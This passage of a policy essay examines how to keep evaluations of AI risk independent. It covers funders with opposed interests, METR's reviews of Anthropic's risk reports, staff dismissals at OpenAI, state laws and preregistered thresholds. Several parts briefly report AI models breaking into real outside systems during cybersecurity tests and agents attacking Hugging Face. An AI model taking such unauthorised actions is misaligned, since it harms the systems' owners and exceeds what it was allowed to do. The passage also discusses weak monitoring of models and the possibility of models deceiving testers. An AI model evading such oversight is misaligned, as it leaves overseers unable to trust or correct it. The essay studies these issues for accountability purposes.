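| Repeat checks | Repeat tests on any model the public can use | Repeating tests on unreleased models and internal records |
| Pay for accuracy | Reward results that a second team can reproduce | Nothing, but many questions have no second reading to compare |
| Penalties | Drop poor evaluators and publish a lab's refusals | Fining a lab or stopping a release |

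The flat fee is the easiest part to copy. Suppose five labs each commit $20 million a year to an independent fund for three years and can't withdraw the money. A lab that dislikes a finding couldn't cut the evaluators' budget until the fourth year, and then by at most a fifth.

Paying for accuracy is harder. A second team can check whether a model is able to exploit a particular software flaw, and a fund could withhold a bonus from an evaluator who got this wrong. There is no comparable check on an estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and rewarding evaluators for agreeing with each other on such questions would teach them to give the conventional answer.

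The lack of penalties may matter most. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, so an accurate report had consequences. A fund's report would have an effect only if customers, insurers, investors or legislators acted on it, and some of them might not read it.

### Funders with opposed interests

A fund supported only by labs would still depend on companies with many interests in common. The Health Effects Institute, an American organisation founded in 1980, avoids this problem. It studies the health effects of vehicle emissions and gets its core funding in roughly equal shares from the US Environmental Protection Agency and from vehicle makers, whose products the agency regulates.

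Funding from two parties with opposite interests can cancel out their biases, even when outsiders don't know which party wants which conclusion. Suppose one funder's stake in a higher estimate is x and the other's is −x. If they have equal influence, their combined stake is 0.5x − 0.5x = 0, whether x is positive or negative. With a 70–30 split of influence, it is 0.7x − 0.3x = 0.4x, so a good part of the bias remains. Exactly opposite stakes are rare, and the arrangement probably depends more on mutual suspicion, since each funder has a reason to object when the other tries to interfere.

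The institute's best-known test was a dispute over the Harvard Six Cities study. Harvard researchers had followed 8,111 people in six American cities and reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* recounts that the findings could be expensive for companies that burned fossil fuels, and that the researchers refused to release participants' confidential health data. Critics accused them of relying on "secret science".

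The Harvard Six Cities Study and a similar one by the American Cancer Society were central to a 1997 debate over the national limit on fine particles in the air. The EPA says that it, Congress and industry all asked the Health Effects Institute to re-examine the evidence. The institute published the results in *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000).

According to the Health Effects Institute, a team led by Daniel Krewski first audited a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published figures, then tested whether the conclusions held up under other statistical models. The audit turned up mistakes, including some missing periods of observation. Restoring these added 14 deaths to the data but did not substantively change the estimated risk. The team reproduced nearly all of the original numbers, including the 26%. Many later studies have also confirmed the findings,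 according to the Harvard Chan School.

This result suited the EPA, which wanted to regulate fine particles, better than it suited industry. But industry had asked for the reanalysis and helped fund the institute that ran it, so it could not easily dismiss the result as the regulator's propaganda. The arrangement also let outsiders check confidential records without publishing them. Labs need this too, because some of their internal records could help attackers or competitors. The main drawback is that the process is slow. The reanalysis came out seven years after the original study, and a frontier lab may replace a model within months.

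### Who would be the opposed funder in AI?

A fund for research on vehicle emissions could easily find funders with opposing interests. This is harder in AI, because a funder that opposes the labs on one claim may agree with them on another.

Charities that worry about AI are the obvious candidates, because they would tend to oppose a lab that wants to show its new model is safe. But a charity that raises money to prevent catastrophe and a lab that profits from alarm could both prefer a high estimate of the danger from AI in general. Developers of open-weight models would resist exaggerated claims about the danger of open models, but they share the labs' interest in a low estimate of the harm that AI products cause today.

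The federal government is not a dependable opponent either. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and in September the president rejected the labs' calls for regulation. A department that funded research under both policies could have wanted opposite results in June and September.

Insurers look more promising because they have an incentive to estimate a lab's risk accurately. An insurer that underestimates the risk pays for the accident, and one that overestimates it loses the business to a competitor. The incentive is weaker if no insurer will cover catastrophic losses, which Anthropic told investors might happen. Insurers as a group may also benefit from fears that sell policies.

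The best available arrangement is probably to combine funding from closed labs, open-weight developers, insurers, charities and governments, with no group providing more than about a quarter. Their interests would not cancel out exactly, but on most questions at least one funder would have a reason to complain if the work became slanted.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews labs' claims about them, is the leading example of an outside evaluator that the labs do not pay. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations made or directed by frontier lab employees. Foundations and individual donors provide most of its money. However, it accepts significant free use of the labs' models, which a lab could stop providing.

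On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks its models had posed between February and July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The public version of Anthropic's report left out some material that the company considered sensitive.

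The argument for "low" risk in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills to do serious harm unnoticed. Another is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the models being either well aligned or not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review can hardly count as independent.

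METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

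The last criticism is the most damaging. If Anthropic would probably have reported "low" risk even when the risk was higher, its report is weak evidence that the risk is low, and readers are mostly relying on METR's own view of what the models could do. That view will also soon be out of date, because Anthropic's next models will be more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. On this point, someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured, which is the error one would expect from a company that wants to show its models are under control. The omission also has an innocent explanation, because examples of how monitoring fails would help anyone trying to evade it.

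The terms of the review let Anthropic redact any part or veto publication, and the reviewers saw only the internal report. Anthropic made no redactions. METR changed some wording and clarified some points after hearing from Anthropic, but kept all its conclusions. The severe criticism appeared six days before Anthropic published its share prospectus, when a company might have been especially tempted to block it.

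An unused veto still weakens the evidence. Readers would never see a review that Anthropic had stopped, so they can't tell whether the published reviews are typical. The reviewers also know about the veto while they write.

An alarming finding could help METR raise money, because its mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI and some of its donors are especially worried about them. METR also needs the labs' cooperation, which gives it a reason to be polite. Its agreement that the risk was low did not help it raise alarm, and its criticism could have strained its relationship with the labs. This is some reason to trust both, though a mixed verdict can also be comfortable for an evaluator that wants to keep both donors and labs happy.

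### What the evaluator could not publish

METR got much more access for its next assessment of Anthropic, which examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

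METR had been more critical of an earlier version of this argument. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR wrote one review of the February report as it stood in April and another that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and explained the differences, so readers could see how much of the criticism those changes would answer.

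An evaluator given greater access may still be unable to publish the evidence it sees. METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

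Evaluators who have the right to say that something is missing can warn readers of the gap, whether the missing evidence is alarming or reassuring. But readers still can't tell from the warning what to conclude. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently, but the public has only METR's interpretation.

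Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people talk about verifying and auditing labs as if the science were further along than it is. An accountant can check a company's figures against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and labs do not make their claims about this in a standard form that an outsider could confirm or refute. She concludes that the evidence itself should be public. If she is right, a trusted evaluator with full access is probably only a partial substitute for publication, because the evaluator's judgement would be as hard to check as the lab's.

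### Evaluators inside the lab

Amodei promised in a September essay that outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, and Anthropic began to provide it the next month. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said that evaluators need to be independent and that this includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

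METR placed six people at Anthropic. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require them to leave out certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The November assessment shows how much a lab can remove without a veto.

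Preparing records for an outside evaluator had already led Anthropic to discover an incident it had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which the models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that in August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case. METR had not found the case itself. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

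The blogger SE Gyges doubts that embedded evaluators can restrain a lab. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

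The criticism about authority is correct. Anthropic invited METR and could end the invitation. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their conclusions. The complaint about social ties is also fair, but harder to act on, because the people who best understand how a frontier model might deceive its testers have often worked at a lab or alongside people who do. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic in September and now works at METR. Choosing evaluators by lot from a longer list would reduce the influence of any one friendship.

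An evaluator without the power to stop a release can still inform people who have some power. METR's October review gave investors, customers and legislators a reason to doubt Anthropic's methods that they could not have found in the public risk report. Such a review is closer to good journalism, which also depends on access that its subjects can withdraw, and Gyges is right that it is not supervision.

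### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a lab learns much from the staff, so it matters whether staff can speak freely. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raised doubts about this. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal broke the story on October 1, reporting that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not say what the information was.

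The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said "talking to METR" was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

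OpenAI confirmed on October 9 that it had fired the researchers for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the three researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI may have been right to enforce its rules, since a lab that builds systems capable of hacking has good reasons to control information about them. The researchers may also be right that the company used those rules against people whose work was inconvenient.

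How the firings affect other staff depends only partly on which side is right. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports that the researchers fear the firings could have a "chilling" effect. An employee who reads both accounts learns that a colleague may have been fired over contact with an invited evaluator, but not which remark or document was the problem, so the cautious response is to say less. Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff now say less.

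Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research there on the risks of human-level AI faced a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. He is a critic of the company, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If he is right, this influence could bias research in either direction, depending on the bill under debate.

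A lab could remove much of the uncertainty in advance. It could give staff a written list of what they may tell an evaluator, let the evaluator choose whom to interview without a manager present, and promise to explain to the evaluator any discipline that follows from an interview. An evaluator could refuse to begin work without these terms.

### What can enforce independence

Where no regulator approves models, much of an evaluator's protection comes from its contract with the lab. METR's earlier contracts required the company's review and approval before publication. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, under contracts that gave the companies no right to approve the industry-wide report. Covering four companies together also makes obstruction less useful, because one company's refusal need not stop an evaluator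 from publishing about the others.

A strong contract would let the evaluator publish without the lab's approval and limit redactions to a few named categories. It would also run for a fixed term, so that the lab could not end the work as soon as it heard a draft conclusion. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, so the public usually cannot sue if an evaluator gives in to pressure in order to win a renewal.

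State laws go further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. As written, this covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so it is one of the few rules already in force that apply whichever way a lab misstates the risk. However, it would be very difficult to prove that an estimate of catastrophic risk is false.

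California's law protects some employees who report serious dangers, but only when they tell particular people, such as the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues with the power to act. It doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, so an employee in Korbak's position would have to rely on a contract or the lab's own policies for protection when talking to METR.

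From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state.

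Like Illinois, Gujarat required audits by law, but they were inaccurate while factories chose and paid the auditors. The Illinois audits may have the same problem if labs choose and pay their auditors, although on some questions a lab's auditor might overstate risks rather than understate them. Illinois could avoid this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fee on developers.

| Arrangement | Date | Can the lab revoke it? |
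|---|---|---|
| METR's place inside Anthropic | Since October 2026 | Yes, subject to any notice the contract requires |
| Free use of models for evaluators | Current | Yes |
| A contractual right to publish | From signing | Not alone while the contract lasts, but the lab can refuse to renew it |
| Money already paid into an independent fund | Hypothetical | No, though it can stop later payments |
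| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | No |

A lab can ask Congress to override a state law. OpenAI sought relief from state AI laws in 2025, and a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft was not clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would have displaced. If Congress passed such a bill before 2028, it could end the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

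## Fixing questions and thresholds before results are known

Even an evaluator whom no lab can silence has to decide what to measure, when to stop testing and what the result means. Anyone who makes those decisions after seeing the data can bias them towards a preferred conclusion, perhaps without noticing. Medical researchers usually guard against this with preregistration, publishing a study's plan before they collect the data. Preregistration helps less in AI risk research, because a plan can specify what researchers will measure but leave open which results would be alarming.

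### What a registered plan does in a drug trial

Suppose a company tests a useless drug against a placebo and records ten outcomes, such as pain, sleep and days off work. If each outcome has an independent 5% chance of favouring the drug by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. The company could then write up that outcome as if the trial had always been about it. A registered plan names one main outcome in advance, so anyone who compares the plan with the published paper can see the switch. Registration doesn't prevent the switch, and it helps only if someone makes the comparison.

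The plan for a drug trial rarely has to explain which result would be good news, because everyone knows what the manufacturer wants.

Suppose a lab registers a plan to count how many of 100 hacking tasks its new model can complete. The model completes 30, and its predecessor completed 10. The lab can tell officials that the model fails at 70% of hacking tasks, and tell investors that the model's hacking skill has tripled. Both statements are true and report the planned outcome. Registration would expose a lab that replaced the hacking tasks with another measure, whichever conclusion it preferred, but it doesn't limit which of these two descriptions the lab uses.

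### Commitments that bind in both directions

The lab could close this gap by writing down, before the test, which results would count as high or low risk. It might say that 25 or more completed tasks would be high, five or fewer would be low, and anything in between would be inconclusive. A result of 30 would then count as high for every audience. A lab could still set the threshold for high risk to suit the conclusion it wanted, such as 60 for reassurance or five for alarm, but critics would be arguing about the threshold before anyone knew whom it would help.

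A promise to publish whatever the result also guards against bias in either direction, as long as outsiders know the study exists and when to expect it. The promise is harder to keep for research on weapons and hacking, because some findings could help attackers. If a lab decides after seeing a result whether it is too dangerous to publish, it will mostly withhold alarming results, and its published record will look too reassuring even if its motives are good. The lab could instead promise to always publish the main figure and withhold only the methods.

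The rules for repeating a test also need to be the same for welcome and unwelcome results. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, and errors are independent between runs. A lab that wants a reassuring result accepts every "low" result, but repeats the test after a "high" one and reports the second run. A dangerous model will then get a "low" report 36% of the time instead of 20%. A lab that wants an alarming result can do the reverse, and a safe model will get a "high" report 36% of the time. If the lab commits to three runs and reports the majority result, it will be right about 90% of the time whether the model is dangerous or safe.

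The effort put into each run also matters, because a model may fail a task only because the testers prompted it badly. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. A tester who stops at the first failure can reach the opposite conclusion about a model from one who keeps trying for a month. Fixing the hours and techniques in advance prevents testers from adjusting their effort in response to the results.

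Blind analysis addresses unconscious bias, which penalties and disclosure can't prevent. The analysts choose how to score and compare the data before they learn which group is which. In a test of AI models, graders could score answers from a new model, its predecessor and a competitor in random order with the names removed. They might still recognise a model's style, which would make the blinding partly ineffective. Blinding also prevents bias only in comparisons between models. A grader who is too generous to all three will still make them all look more capable than they are.

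Researchers who disagree can also run a study together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. The two sides agree on a test, and each writes down beforehand what it expects and which result would change its mind. Neither side can then easily blame an unwelcome result on the design, because both approved it. This doesn't require knowing what the lab wants, because each side already has a reason to resist a test that favors the other. But the two sides must really disagree about the thing being tested. Two people who disagree about the risk of extinction may make the same prediction about how an AI model will do on a hacking test, in which case the result wouldn't settle their disagreement.

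### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used several of these safeguards in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

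The trial's funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by frontier labs; Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological threats; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders about the design but gave them no authority over it. Staff at six AI companies also helped design and run the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, so the industry could influence that decision but could not veto it alone.

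It is hard to say which result the labs would have preferred. A finding that the models gave no help would have supported wider releases with fewer filters, while a finding that they helped a lot would have shown that they were useful for difficult science. Sentinel Bio's work would have been easier to justify if the models had helped.

Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants started. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. They registered a detailed statistical plan after the trial had begun but before the analysts knew who had used AI.

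| Result | With AI | Internet only | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | Main outcome |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | Secondary outcome |
| Completed cell culture, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | Supporting analysis |
| Success on a typical task, all tasks pooled | 1.42 times the internet-only rate | – | Added after the results |

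A lab that wanted reassurance could point to the top row, where the AI group did slightly worse. It could add that both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and that the AI users grew less convinced over the weeks that the models were helping them. Someone who wanted to raise alarm could point out that the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, finished the cell culture about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues include both readings in their summary, reporting no substantial increase in completion but a modest benefit.

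Because of the registered plan, nobody can honestly present this as a trial about cell culture that found a significant benefit. The cell-culture result just missed the usual 5% standard among all participants (p = 0.059) and met it among those who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). But the trial tested four secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple tests. If AI had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, at least one would still meet the standard about 19% of the time. Hong and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that AI "did improve" performance in cell culture, a stronger claim than their analysis of all participants supports.

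Blinding also protected the trial against the suspicion that the researchers had changed their statistical test to bury an alarming finding. The original registration specified a z-test. Hong and colleagues replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which works better with small numbers, because so few people had completed the core tasks. The change could have decided whether the cell culture result counted as significant, since a z-test without a small-sample correction gives a p-value of about 0.04 with the published counts. But the researchers made the change before they knew who had used AI, so they could not have known which way it would affect the result.

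The researchers also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure after the laboratory work had ended. Participants had received too little material to reach the original threshold reliably. Because the researchers were still blinded, they could not have used this change to favour one group. But a lower threshold can raise both groups' success rates, and so the share of novices who appear able to produce a virus. Both groups' rates were still low, but a headline about that share would depend on a choice of threshold that blinding did not protect from bias.

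The plan did much less to stop people from treating the main result as proof of safety. The ratio between the two groups was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut completions by three-quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the other group to finish, and the experts and superforecasters they surveyed had expected 27% and 12%. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

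Suppose the researchers had also registered a rule for interpreting the ratio: high risk if the whole interval lay above 1, low risk if the whole interval lay below 2, and otherwise inconclusive. The result would have been inconclusive, so they could not have reported either "AI helps novices make viruses" or "AI gives novices no dangerous help" as the trial's finding. If AI made no difference and people completed the task at the rate seen in the internet-only group, a trial would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as this trial had, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

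The rule would also have had to specify a scale. In percentage points, the same counts are consistent with an effect of AI anywhere from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 7, which excludes the 21.6-point rise that the trial was designed to detect. If the researchers had defined low risk as a rise of less than 10 points, the main result would have counted as reassuring. The ratio is probably the better scale for a rare disaster, because doubling a small number of capable attackers roughly doubles the danger, but either scale would be defensible if chosen in advance.

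A prior commitment should also specify which models and tasks a result will cover. The participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn that their findings may not be suitable for estimating the worst that frontier models could do. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so success would not have meant that a novice could do the whole job alone. Stating these limits in advance would stop a lab from citing the trial as evidence that a model released a year later is safe, and would stop a critic from treating success in the trial as proof that a novice could make a weapon.

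### Thresholds that the lab can move

Labs make similar commitments in their safety policies. They describe a dangerous ability, called a threshold, and say in advance what they will do if a model has it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a specialist the project would otherwise need, one of a few hundred in the world. Anthropic attaches no test score to this description and says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

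Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and its more heavily safeguarded counterpart, Fable 5.2, on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic had reached the same verdict on the previous version, Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that verdict and noted a reliance on evaluations that need a lot of human work. It also found that the newest automated test for the threshold dated from May.

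The November judgement may well be right. But Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer also decides how to interpret the policy. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic could still have released it, but would have had to extend its protections to more uses. A lab that wants to sell a model without extra restrictions therefore has a reason to decide that the model is still below a vaguely worded threshold.

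A lab can also change the thresholds themselves. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. On May 26, two weeks before it released Mythos 5, it changed the higher biology threshold, saying only that the new wording would better track the threat it was worried about. On July 8 it narrowed the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the new definition, a model does not cross the threshold if it makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slow progress enough that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to catch a runaway acceleration. Five weeks later it published a risk report using that definition.

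Neither date proves that Anthropic moved a threshold to get a model past it. Anthropic publishes a log of changes with each new version, so outsiders can look for such a motive, but the log doesn't show whether Anthropic already knew how its next model would score.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the February rewrite: the political climate had turned against regulation; some of the strictest safeguards, including protection against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to put in place; and the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but it called the results ambiguous, especially because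 more powerful models come out before such studies finish. It did not name the trial, but Hong and colleagues had published theirs six days earlier, and those results were indeed ambiguous.

The old policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Anthropic argues that if a careful lab stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. It also points out that the new risk reports still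 rely largely on what the company says about itself.

Anthropic's reasons are plausible, and a lab that could never correct a bad threshold would be stuck with its early mistakes. But a threshold that the lab can reinterpret gives outsiders weak protection. A threshold matters most when a model is about to cross it, which is also when the lab has most to gain from reinterpreting it. A lab that profits from alarm could use the same freedom to announce a crossing early.

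Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help keep it to its mission. Since April, the Trust has also been able to order an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Without such an order, the policy requires an outside review only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and that the public report omits important information. Anthropic therefore largely controls whether the requirement applies.

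Hong and colleagues also changed their criteria, but they did so before they knew which group the change would help. A lab could follow a similar rule by applying a revised threshold only to models whose training had not yet begun. It could then fix an error in the threshold without changing whether a model it had already tested passed or failed. It could also sign a contract giving an outside evaluator the final say on what the threshold means, and neither step requires a regulator.

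### Which safeguards need what

The table sorts the safeguards by whether using them requires knowing which conclusion the lab prefers, and by whether they need a regulator.

| Safeguard | Needs a known preferred finding? | Needs a regulator? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval that makes the seller prove its product safe | Yes | Yes | Guards against false reassurance but not exaggerated danger |
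| Giving extra trust to findings against interest | Yes | No | Fails if the reader guesses the interest wrongly |
| Fines for misleading claims in either direction | No | Yes | Estimates of catastrophe are hard to prove false |
| Evaluators that labs must accept by random assignment | No | Yes | All the evaluators may rely on the same flawed test |
| Funding from groups with opposed interests | No | No | The funders may agree on some questions |
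| A registered main outcome | No | No | Leaves the meaning of the result open |
| Written definitions of high and low risk | No | No | The lab may choose a convenient bar or scale |
| A promise to publish every result | No | No | The lab may exempt results it calls dangerous |
| Equal rules for stopping and repeating tests | No | No | Outsiders may never learn of extra runs |
| Blind analysis | No | No | Protects comparisons but not overall levels |
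| Joint studies by researchers who disagree | No | No | Both sides may share a mistake |
| A threshold the lab interprets and revises alone | No | No | The lab can move it just before it applies |
| A threshold with delayed revisions and an outside interpreter | No | No, if the lab agrees by contract | The lab can refuse to renew the contract |
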